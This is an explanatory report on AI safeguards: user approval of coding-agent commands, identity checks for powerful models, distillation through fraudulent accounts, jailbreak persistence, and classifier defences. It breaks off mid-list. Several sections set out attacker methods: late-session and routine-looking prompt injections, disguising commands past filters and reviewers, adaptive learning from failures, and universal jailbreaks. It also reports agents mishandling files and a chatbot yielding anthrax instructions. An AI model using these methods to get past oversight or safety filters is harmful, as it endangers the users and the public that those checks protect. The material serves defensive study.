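Defenders of training can reply that lessons nobody reads are a poor test of training. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not finish it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. However, employees who finished a non-interactive page did no better than those who did not finish it, which suggests that the interactive exercise did teach people something.

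Proofpoint, which sells the training platform that UC San Diego Health used, responded that the results were predictable given what is known about how people learn. IEEE Transmitter (2025) recommends combining modern training methods with technology. Both could be right, but making employees finish their training may not be enough. UC San Diego Health also requires annual training, and Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had completed it and how often they failed.

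Staff can protect one another by reporting suspicious emails. Employees at the company that Lain and colleagues studied had a button for this and used it at a steady rate for 15 months. About 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. By comparison, security firms and others took about nine hours on average to detect the phishing campaigns that Oest and colleagues studied.

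Reporting keeps working because it does not need everyone to be careful. Employees reported about 9% of the fake emails and took a dangerous action on about 4%. If 100 people receive the same email and act independently at those rates, there is a less than 0.01% chance that nobody reports it and a less than 2% chance that nobody falls for it. Someone may fall for the email before anyone reports it, but the company can still delete it from everyone else's inbox.

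The reports need not all be correct either. About a third concerned spam or harmless emails, but automatic checks handled most reports, leaving the company's IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to judge. In the last five months, employees reported emails belonging to 252 real campaigns. Reporting protects less against a fraud aimed at one accounts clerk, because nobody else receives the email.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

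An AI coding agent can ask its user for permission more often in a day than most people see a security warning in a month. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts, slightly below the 97% it reported in August. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because if only one command in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

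Comparing kinds of approval gives better evidence. According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of Claude's requests to run a command or change a file, but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Users surely reject some of those plans because of taste rather than danger. Plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

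Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and users with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. They may be moving from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. In the study, reposted by the Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic cautions that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

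Independent surveys also suggest that attention fades. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. These figures are probably too low, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading the requests.

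Developers who carefully review their agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

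Of the developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could have affected both awareness and approval habits. As with phishing, telling people about the danger may do little to change their behavior.

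Poor approvals have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. (Some cases involved both.)

### When fewer prompts catch more harm

In an invented example, an AI agent asks a developer for approval 200 times a day, and one command in 10,000 is harmful. A year of 250 working days brings 50,000 prompts and five harmful commands. Suppose the developer would catch 80% of harmful commands if prompts were very rare, and that this detection rate halves with every 50 prompts a day:

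D(n) = 80% × 2^(−n/50)

where n is the number of prompts a day. At 200 prompts the detection rate is 5%, so the developer catches one harmful command every four years.

The software could instead let some commands run without asking. The share of all harmful commands that the developer catches is then S × D(n), where S is the share that still produce a prompt. If the software drops prompts at random, S is n/200. A filter that drops the safest-looking commands should do better. The table uses invented values of S for such a filter:

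| Prompts a day | Detection rate | Harm caught, dropping at random | Harmful commands the filter still shows | Harm caught with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 95% | 19% |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 90% | 36% |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 80% | 49% |
| 5 | 75% | 2% | 40% | 30% |

Even dropping three quarters of the prompts at random would double the number of harmful commands the developer catches. The developer would see only a quarter of the harmful commands but would be eight times as likely to catch each one they saw. With the filter, the best of these options is 20 prompts a day, when the developer catches 2.4 of the year's five harmful commands. At five prompts a day, the filter hides too many of the harmful commands.

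In general, cutting the prompts from N to n catches more harm when

S > D(N) / D(n)

If the filter cuts prompts from 200 to 20, S only has to exceed 8%. But if attention held up better, so that detection fell only from 60% at 20 prompts to 50% at 200, the filter would do slightly worse than asking every time, catching 48% of the harm instead of 50%.

An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that fewer prompts do not always help. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked 60% of those seven.

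Another group wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act. They answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and when it asked about one of the seven, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, as the training page did for some employees in the phishing trial, but Yan did not test this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended. In a third group, an AI model approved the actions it judged safe. This cut the prompts to 10, and people blocked 54% of the seven. The day had only 18 actions, so people had little fatigue that fewer prompts could reduce.

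The rarity of dangerous actions may matter more than the number of prompts. Yan's participants blocked 60% of out-of-bounds actions when these made up seven of 18. Anthropic's paid testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, refused only about 17% of those that came early in a session. The low-prevalence effect could explain part of that gap, but the people, tasks and prompts also differed.

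If people miss harmful prompts mainly because they are rare, the filter in the example would help less than the table suggests. At 20 prompts a day, one prompt in 1,250 would be harmful, so the developer would see one about every three months. A company could plant fake dangerous commands that do nothing when someone approves them. Staff would then see dangerous-looking commands more often, and the company could measure how many they catch, though staff might start to assume that every strange prompt is a test.

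### How attackers use inattention

The harmful commands discussed so far appeared at random, as an agent's unintentional mistakes might, but an adaptive attacker can choose them. For example, the attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, to get a harmful command in front of a developer.

Attackers can benefit from sending dangerous commands late in a session. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer of them then, so an attacker could make about three times as many attempts for each refusal. Outsiders usually cannot see how many prompts someone has answered, so they may have to guess from the time of day or the length of the task. Attackers can also create fatigue themselves, as they did by sending repeated login prompts to the Uber contractor.

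An attacker probably gains more by making a request look routine. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% of respondents said they checked unexpected requests more carefully, so a request that fits the task is likely to get less attention. Users have also learned from earlier harmless prompts what a normal one looks like. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks ordinary but does not show what the script contains.

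Attackers can disguise commands to get past the filter as well as the developer. Suppose the filter in the example shows the developer only 20% of an attacker's disguised commands, and the developer catches 30% of those instead of 61%. The two checks would stop 6% of the attacks, compared with 49% of the random mistakes. A company that tested its safeguard only on mistakes would badly overestimate how well it stops attackers.

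Showing what a command would change, not just its text, should make a harmful command harder to disguise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. They may have been more cautious to begin with, but they also had something concrete to check.

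## Identity checks on who may use a powerful model

A request for help breaking into a company's network may come from a criminal or from a tester the company hired, and the wording may be identical. A filter that checks only the request will either refuse some honest professionals or help some criminals. When Anthropic relaunched its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it said it expected to block hacking tests, exploit writing and similar work until it could better limit them to "known good actors". Developers use identity checks to identify such people and give them access to abilities the public does not get.

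### Who gets in, and who decides

Opening an ordinary account usually requires little more than contact details and a means of payment. Some developers also restrict access by region. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A user's IP address gives a rough location, but it does not show their nationality or who owns their employer. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from two new models in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

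Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for selected defenders of important software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself, so that they could find flaws before criminals had a similar model. In June some partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic chooses the partners, but after the June order it restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations only once the government approved.

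Biologists have had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model in August 2026, which made Fable 5 unusable for professional research. Anthropic now also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

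OpenAI takes applications from a wider group. Its programme for cybersecurity began in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and it later added further tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The programme is now called Daybreak:

| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as analysing malware | Identity and intended use, plus account security for individuals |
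| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and a specialised security model | The organisation, its security skills and the work it plans |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | A newer specialised model | A separate approval, the security set-up and the internet addresses that requests come from |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check for individuals includes a government ID. OpenAI decides on every application, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Support staff will not tell rejected individuals which check they failed. This must frustrate honest applicants, but it gives an adaptive attacker less to learn from.

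### What OpenAI checks after approval

An identity check establishes who applied for an account, but someone else may be using it six months later because the owner lent it, sold it or lost it to a thief. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to keep a paid plan, strong account security and a physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the private key must be impossible to copy off the device.

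Members who switch off the extra security or remove their last qualifying key can lose access. To get it back, they must verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still turn them down. These rules make it much harder to steal an approved account through phishing, but they do not stop an approved member from handing the key to someone else.

OpenAI forbids members to resell access or share it with outsiders, and they may test only systems they own or have permission to test. An identity document cannot show whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, so this part of the safeguard depends mostly on members following the rules and on OpenAI noticing when they don't. Some filters still apply to approved members, which limits what a dishonest member can do.

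The verification process can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the individual accounts affected and asked their owners to apply again. It could remove access because the models run on computers it controls.

### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Developers routinely train weaker models on the output of their own stronger ones, a technique called distillation, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do this with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

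The three companies got around the ban on access from China by using resellers, who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to make it harder to spot. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

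Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. Many vetted-access programmes are also meant for security research, so impostors are likely to apply to them.

This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, which it uses to argue for export controls, but the evidence it describes is specific. User accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

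Stricter identity checks should do more against bulk copying than against one determined attacker, because bulk copying takes many accounts. The campaigns used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and averaged about 670 exchanges on each. If each account cost $20 to set up, a figure assumed for illustration, the total would be $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. If a stricter check raised the price to $500, the total would be $12 million, or 75 cents per exchange, and copying might no longer be worthwhile. A criminal who wants help with a single attack needs only one account and would pay the $500 once.

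### Forged documents and hidden locations

How much a stricter check hinders an attacker depends on how hard the documents are to fake. Banks have more experience with fake documents than AI developers do, because they have been opening accounts online for years. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that since 2023 banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly fake identity documents meant to get past their checks. Criminals were altering or generating photographs and combining them with stolen or invented personal details.

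Many services also ask for a selfie or live video to compare with the document. FinCEN's warning signs include customers who have suspicious technical problems during a live check and try to switch to another method. Banks often detected the fakes by reviewing the documents again after opening the account, so AI developers have good reason to repeat their checks too. FinCEN's warning is based on what banks noticed and reported, so it cannot show how many fakes succeeded.

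People can fake their location more easily than a passport. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another country, so a website that applies a rule only to British visitors may fail to apply it to those using a VPN. This workaround became common on 25 July 2025, when UK law began to require pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. According to *Online Nation 2025*, a report by the regulator Ofcom, the number of daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before that date to more than 1.4 million in mid-August. By November it had fallen to around 900,000, so about a third of the increase remained.

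Those figures include adults who did not want to show identification, so they don't show how many children got past the checks or whether children saw less pornography. They do suggest that many people will try an easy bypass within weeks and that most won't keep using it. A company copying a model has much more to gain than a casual website visitor, so it is more likely to keep paying for a bypass as long as it works.

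### When anyone can download a similar model

Even a perfect identity check serves no purpose once anyone can download a model that does the same things. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

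Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one on 3 December 2026. The open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score on a broad index of abilities 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out.

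In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

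The two estimates differ partly because they compare different models on different tests, seven weeks apart. But Epoch AI also found a shorter lag on its overall index, averaging four months in the first part of 2026. One likely reason is that closed models became much better at hacking in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 had passed GPT-5.4, released in March, but had not caught up with either of the April models.

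Developers of open-weight models can also hold back hacking skills. According to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. This cannot explain Epoch's figure, because Moonshot announced the model eight days after Epoch published. But it means the model behind the three-month overall lag may do little to shorten the lag in cybersecurity.

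Open-weight models sometimes trail closed ones by less in cybersecurity than overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and its cybersecurity abilities similar to those of one from February 2026, a lag of about four. For the same model, AISI estimated a lag of four months on short security tasks and just under seven on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

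Project Glasswing's head start was in the same range. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that malicious actors now had access to a similarly capable model. In their tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Epoch AI still scored GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, but attackers only need a model that is good enough. In a study listed in Epoch's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

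Price is unlikely to deter attackers either. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it matched.

A developer can start a new period of protection by restricting its next, more capable model and relaxing the rules on older ones. OpenAI's tiers already work somewhat like this. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless their organisation has Daybreak Red.

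### What a few months of restricted access can achieve

A temporary restriction can have lasting benefits if defenders use the time well. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, but once users have installed a fix, an attacker with an equally good model can no longer exploit the flaw.

Identity checks also help after an attacker has gained access. Anthropic used payment details and other traces to link thousands of accounts to three companies, and a verified identity gives investigators more information. Developers can close an account as soon as they discover misuse, although the resellers' networks show that a ban achieves little if a replacement account is cheap. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but that together with its other safeguards they meaningfully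 reduce the risk.

Identity checks burden honest users with paperwork and delays, and sometimes exclude them. Daybreak is not available in every region, and individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. An independent researcher may therefore have to use an open-weight model for work that a large company can do with OpenAI's best model.

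## Repeated attempts against a model's safety filters

Someone who fails an identity check can still open an ordinary account and try to get harmful help from the public model. If the model refuses, they can change the request and ask again. Most jailbreak attempts fail, so an attacker's chance of success depends largely on how many attempts they get and how much they learn from each failure.

### The layers an attacker has to get past

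Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers on requests and answers, which can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Later, software or staff look for suspicious patterns in account activity, and the developer can restrict or ban accounts that look dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors activity inside the family's two more capable models as they write. If this activity suggests that harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Other software scans across several conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal.

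Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance that any one attempt works. Account review mainly limits the number of attempts.

### How small chances add up

An attacker sends a request, looks at the response, revises the request and tries again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because the attacker gets nothing only if every try fails. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99.9% of tries, so that p is 0.1%. A single try is almost hopeless. But the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999^1000, or 36.8%, so an attacker who makes that many has a 63.2% chance of getting through at least once.

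Account bans reduce n, the number of tries. If the developer bans each account after 20 failed tries, an attacker with five accounts gets 100 tries and a 9.5% chance of success. Making 1,000 tries takes 50 accounts. These would cost $1,000 at the $20 price assumed earlier for accounts with looser identity checks, or $25,000 at the $500 price assumed for accounts with stricter checks.

Learning raises p. Suppose each failure teaches the attacker enough to add 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next try works:

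| Number of tries | Chance of success if p stays at 0.1% | Chance of success if the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 300 | 26% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

A limit of 100 tries works fairly well against an attacker who guesses at random but badly against one who learns, even though the learner's chance of success, p, is still only about 1.1% on the hundredth try. The developer can respond by making p fall as its suspicion of a user grows. OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively, and it has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for those users.

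The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because real tries are not independent. If half of all attackers have a 0.2% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is still 0.1%, but only 43% of attackers will succeed within 1,000 tries.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful requests, because an attacker needs to find only one. OpenAI says that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true if one failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, as a ban might. If the attacker can retry just the exchange that failed, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. At an average of 1,000 tries per exchange, an attack with 50 exchanges would take 50,000 tries, compared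 with 1,000 for a universal jailbreak that was equally hard to find.

### Attackers who remember their failures

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of repeated tries by having AI models attack one another. In each of 21 scenarios the defending model had a job to do and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make it break the rule. The attacker could see all its earlier tries and the defender's answers, while the defender started afresh each round. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests altogether:

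| Defending model | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have made all three models look nearly unbreakable. The attacks' success rate was still rising at round 15, when Jain and colleagues stopped to save computing costs.

To test whether extra tries alone explained this result, the researchers used three of the scenarios to compare attackers who could see their earlier tries with attackers who could not. Both groups had 15 tries per contest. Those who could see their earlier tries won 13 of 36 contests, and those who could not won none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that learning mattered much more than persistence.

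Memory also helped the defender. When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, attackers won 31% of contests instead of 57%. Real attackers can often avoid this by starting a new conversation, so developers have good reason to look for patterns across conversations. Attackers can then spread their attempts over several accounts, and the developer has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

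Learning how to attack one model is often of little use against another. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks word for word, the attacks worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against the other two. However, attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays.

These percentages don't measure how often attackers would get past a commercial model's full set of safeguards. The defending models had no separate classifiers, and nobody reviewed accounts. Many of the scenarios also tested prompt injection instead of direct requests for harmful help.

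### Why fixed tests misled

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had done very well in their developers' own tests. Some added instructions reminding the model of its real task. Others trained the model on known attacks, filtered its inputs, or relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. A standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two of the instruction-based defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against one defence that used training, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

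Many of the original tests reused attacks that had worked on older models. Developers had often trained or tuned their defences on similar examples, so a good score mainly showed that the defence recognised attacks like those. Real attackers switch to different methods, as the fraudsters did with the callback rule.

Some developers ran automated attacks against their own defences, but usually with general-purpose programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used programs that scored each attempt, kept the best ones and built on them. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

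Knowing how a defence works helps attackers, but they can sometimes succeed without that knowledge. The automated search beat one of the secret checks 76% of the time with no information about it, and 95% of the time with a full description.

The study shows that these defences can be broken, but it doesn't measure how long they would last in use. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and nobody banned the attackers for repeated attempts. When attacking filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which shows an attacker whether a failed attempt came close. A developer can hide that information. Even with that access, the program got past one of the four filters only 71% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the other three.

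Fixed tests are still a cheap way to find weak safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests about hacking and weapons capable of mass casualties. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known methods and another 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area:

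| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert tries | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, expertise raised the success rate from about 6% to 77%, so p depends heavily on who is attacking. The two models that resisted every attempt are clearly better protected against these attacks, but 1,000 failed attempts in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 0.3% per random try. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so their test did not measure how well the two models would resist an adaptive attacker.

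### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI also has its own experts attack leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took the testers 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. They had also broken every other system they tested.

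The comparison covers two different tasks, because the testers found and used an already public weakness against the earlier system but had to invent a new attack against the later one. Seven hours is therefore how long it took to discover an attack. If that attack became public and nobody fixed the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes. Seven hours is also less than one expert's working day, though UK AISI thinks a novice would need far longer.

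In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the team that does these tests, called expert time "a pretty rough metric". He argued that the gains came from developers' effort and investment, not from models becoming more capable. His best evidence is that his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The model was equally capable in both cases, but its developer had put much more work into protecting against biological misuse.

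UK AISI also compared models in a public attack competition. The models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks. Effort could explain the rest, but nobody measured it directly, and the test is an imperfect measure of capability.

Later models fit Davies's view fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5, but without the classifiers it handled the most dangerous biology requests slightly less safely. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It trained GPT-6 Astra with new methods, and the model refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker with eight independent tries would have about a 50% chance of getting past the model's own refusals, so the classifiers still matter.

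Attackers have put in more effort too. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes it much easier to try many times because the expert no longer has to write each attempt. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. It eventually gave them a list of materials and instructions. A member of the public sending that many prompts from one account should be fairly easy to spot.

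The newspaper also reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 disclose that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had more access to the system than ordinary users have. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after the launch, but their test excluded adaptive attacks. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses by then. None of these 2026 results gives a time for biological misuse, so they cannot show whether the seven-hour figure has gone up or down.

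### Two-stage classifiers

Checking every conversation carefully takes a lot of extra computing. Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system, which they built at Anthropic. It works in two stages:

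1. A very simple classifier, called a probe, checks every conversation by reading the model's internal activity. The model has to produce this activity anyway, so reading it costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe finds a conversation suspicious, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the two classifiers' scores to decide whether to block the answer.

Reading the question and answer together helps because an answer can look harmless on its own. The probe can have a high rate of false alarms because each one leads only to a closer look by the second stage. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all queries.

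The combination is also stronger because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. If each missed a random 10% of attacks and an attack had to fool both, only 1% would get through. If both missed the same 10%, the second classifier would add nothing. OpenAI similarly trains its models' refusals separately from its biology classifiers so they are less likely to fail together.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions of the system. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

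| System | Tries | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, checking requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

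The saving in computing is very large, and Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The improvement in security is less certain because the estimate is based on a single successful attack. If the final system had been no stronger than the older one, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one successful attack in 198,000 independent tries.

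In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage version without the probe either, but experts outside it later did, using automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more capable group would also fail.

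One success in 198,000 tries is also less reassuring if attackers have many accounts. The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying its models used about 24,000 accounts. An attacker who made 20 tries on each of that many accounts would make 480,000 tries and, at the testers' rate, have a 91% chance of at least one success. Few criminals can run an operation that large, and a developer would have a good chance of noticing it.

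Some attacks that get past classifiers make the model less useful. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% when testers used two methods that had helped to beat the older system. Someone who succeeded with either method would have got worse advice than an ordinary user, so some protection remained even after the classifiers failed. But one method lowered the score much less than the other, which suggests that attackers can look for methods that preserve more of the model's performance.

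### What filters cost ordinary users

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and most of the refused queries are probably harmless because so few users are attackers. Anthropic calls this rate an 87% improvement on its original classifiers. It is about a third lower than the rate for the later version of the older system in the table.

Refusals also fall unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. A virologist may trigger the filter every day, while someone planning holidays may never trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. OpenAI's filters against hacking affect security professionals in the same way. The filters for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI lets blocked users retry the request on a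 less capable model.

Counting refusals doesn't capture all the ways a defence can make a model worse for legitimate users. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) draws on 279,000 attacks from a public game in which players try to trick AI systems, along with data from harmless use. It measures a defence's effect on legitimate users separately from how well it stops attackers, and allows for attackers who adapt over several steps. Defences built into the model, such as extra instructions, could make it less useful even when they blocked nothing.

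The study recommends limiting what an application can be used for, combining several layers of defence, and using defences that adapt to what users do. One adaptive defence is to treat flagged accounts more strictly. This doesn't affect most users, but a security researcher who tests software all day can easily look like an attacker.

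## What a patch achieves and what it costs

When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can retrain its classifiers to block it, which engineers call a patch. A patch to a closed model reaches every user at once because the model runs on the developer's computers, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install its fixes. But a jailbreak seldom comes from a specific mistake that a programmer can correct, as a software flaw usually does, so the developer has to teach a classifier to recognise a kind of request. The classifier may then miss a reworded version or start blocking harmless requests that look similar.

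### The patch cycle

A typical repair goes through seven steps:

1. Someone reports the jailbreak.
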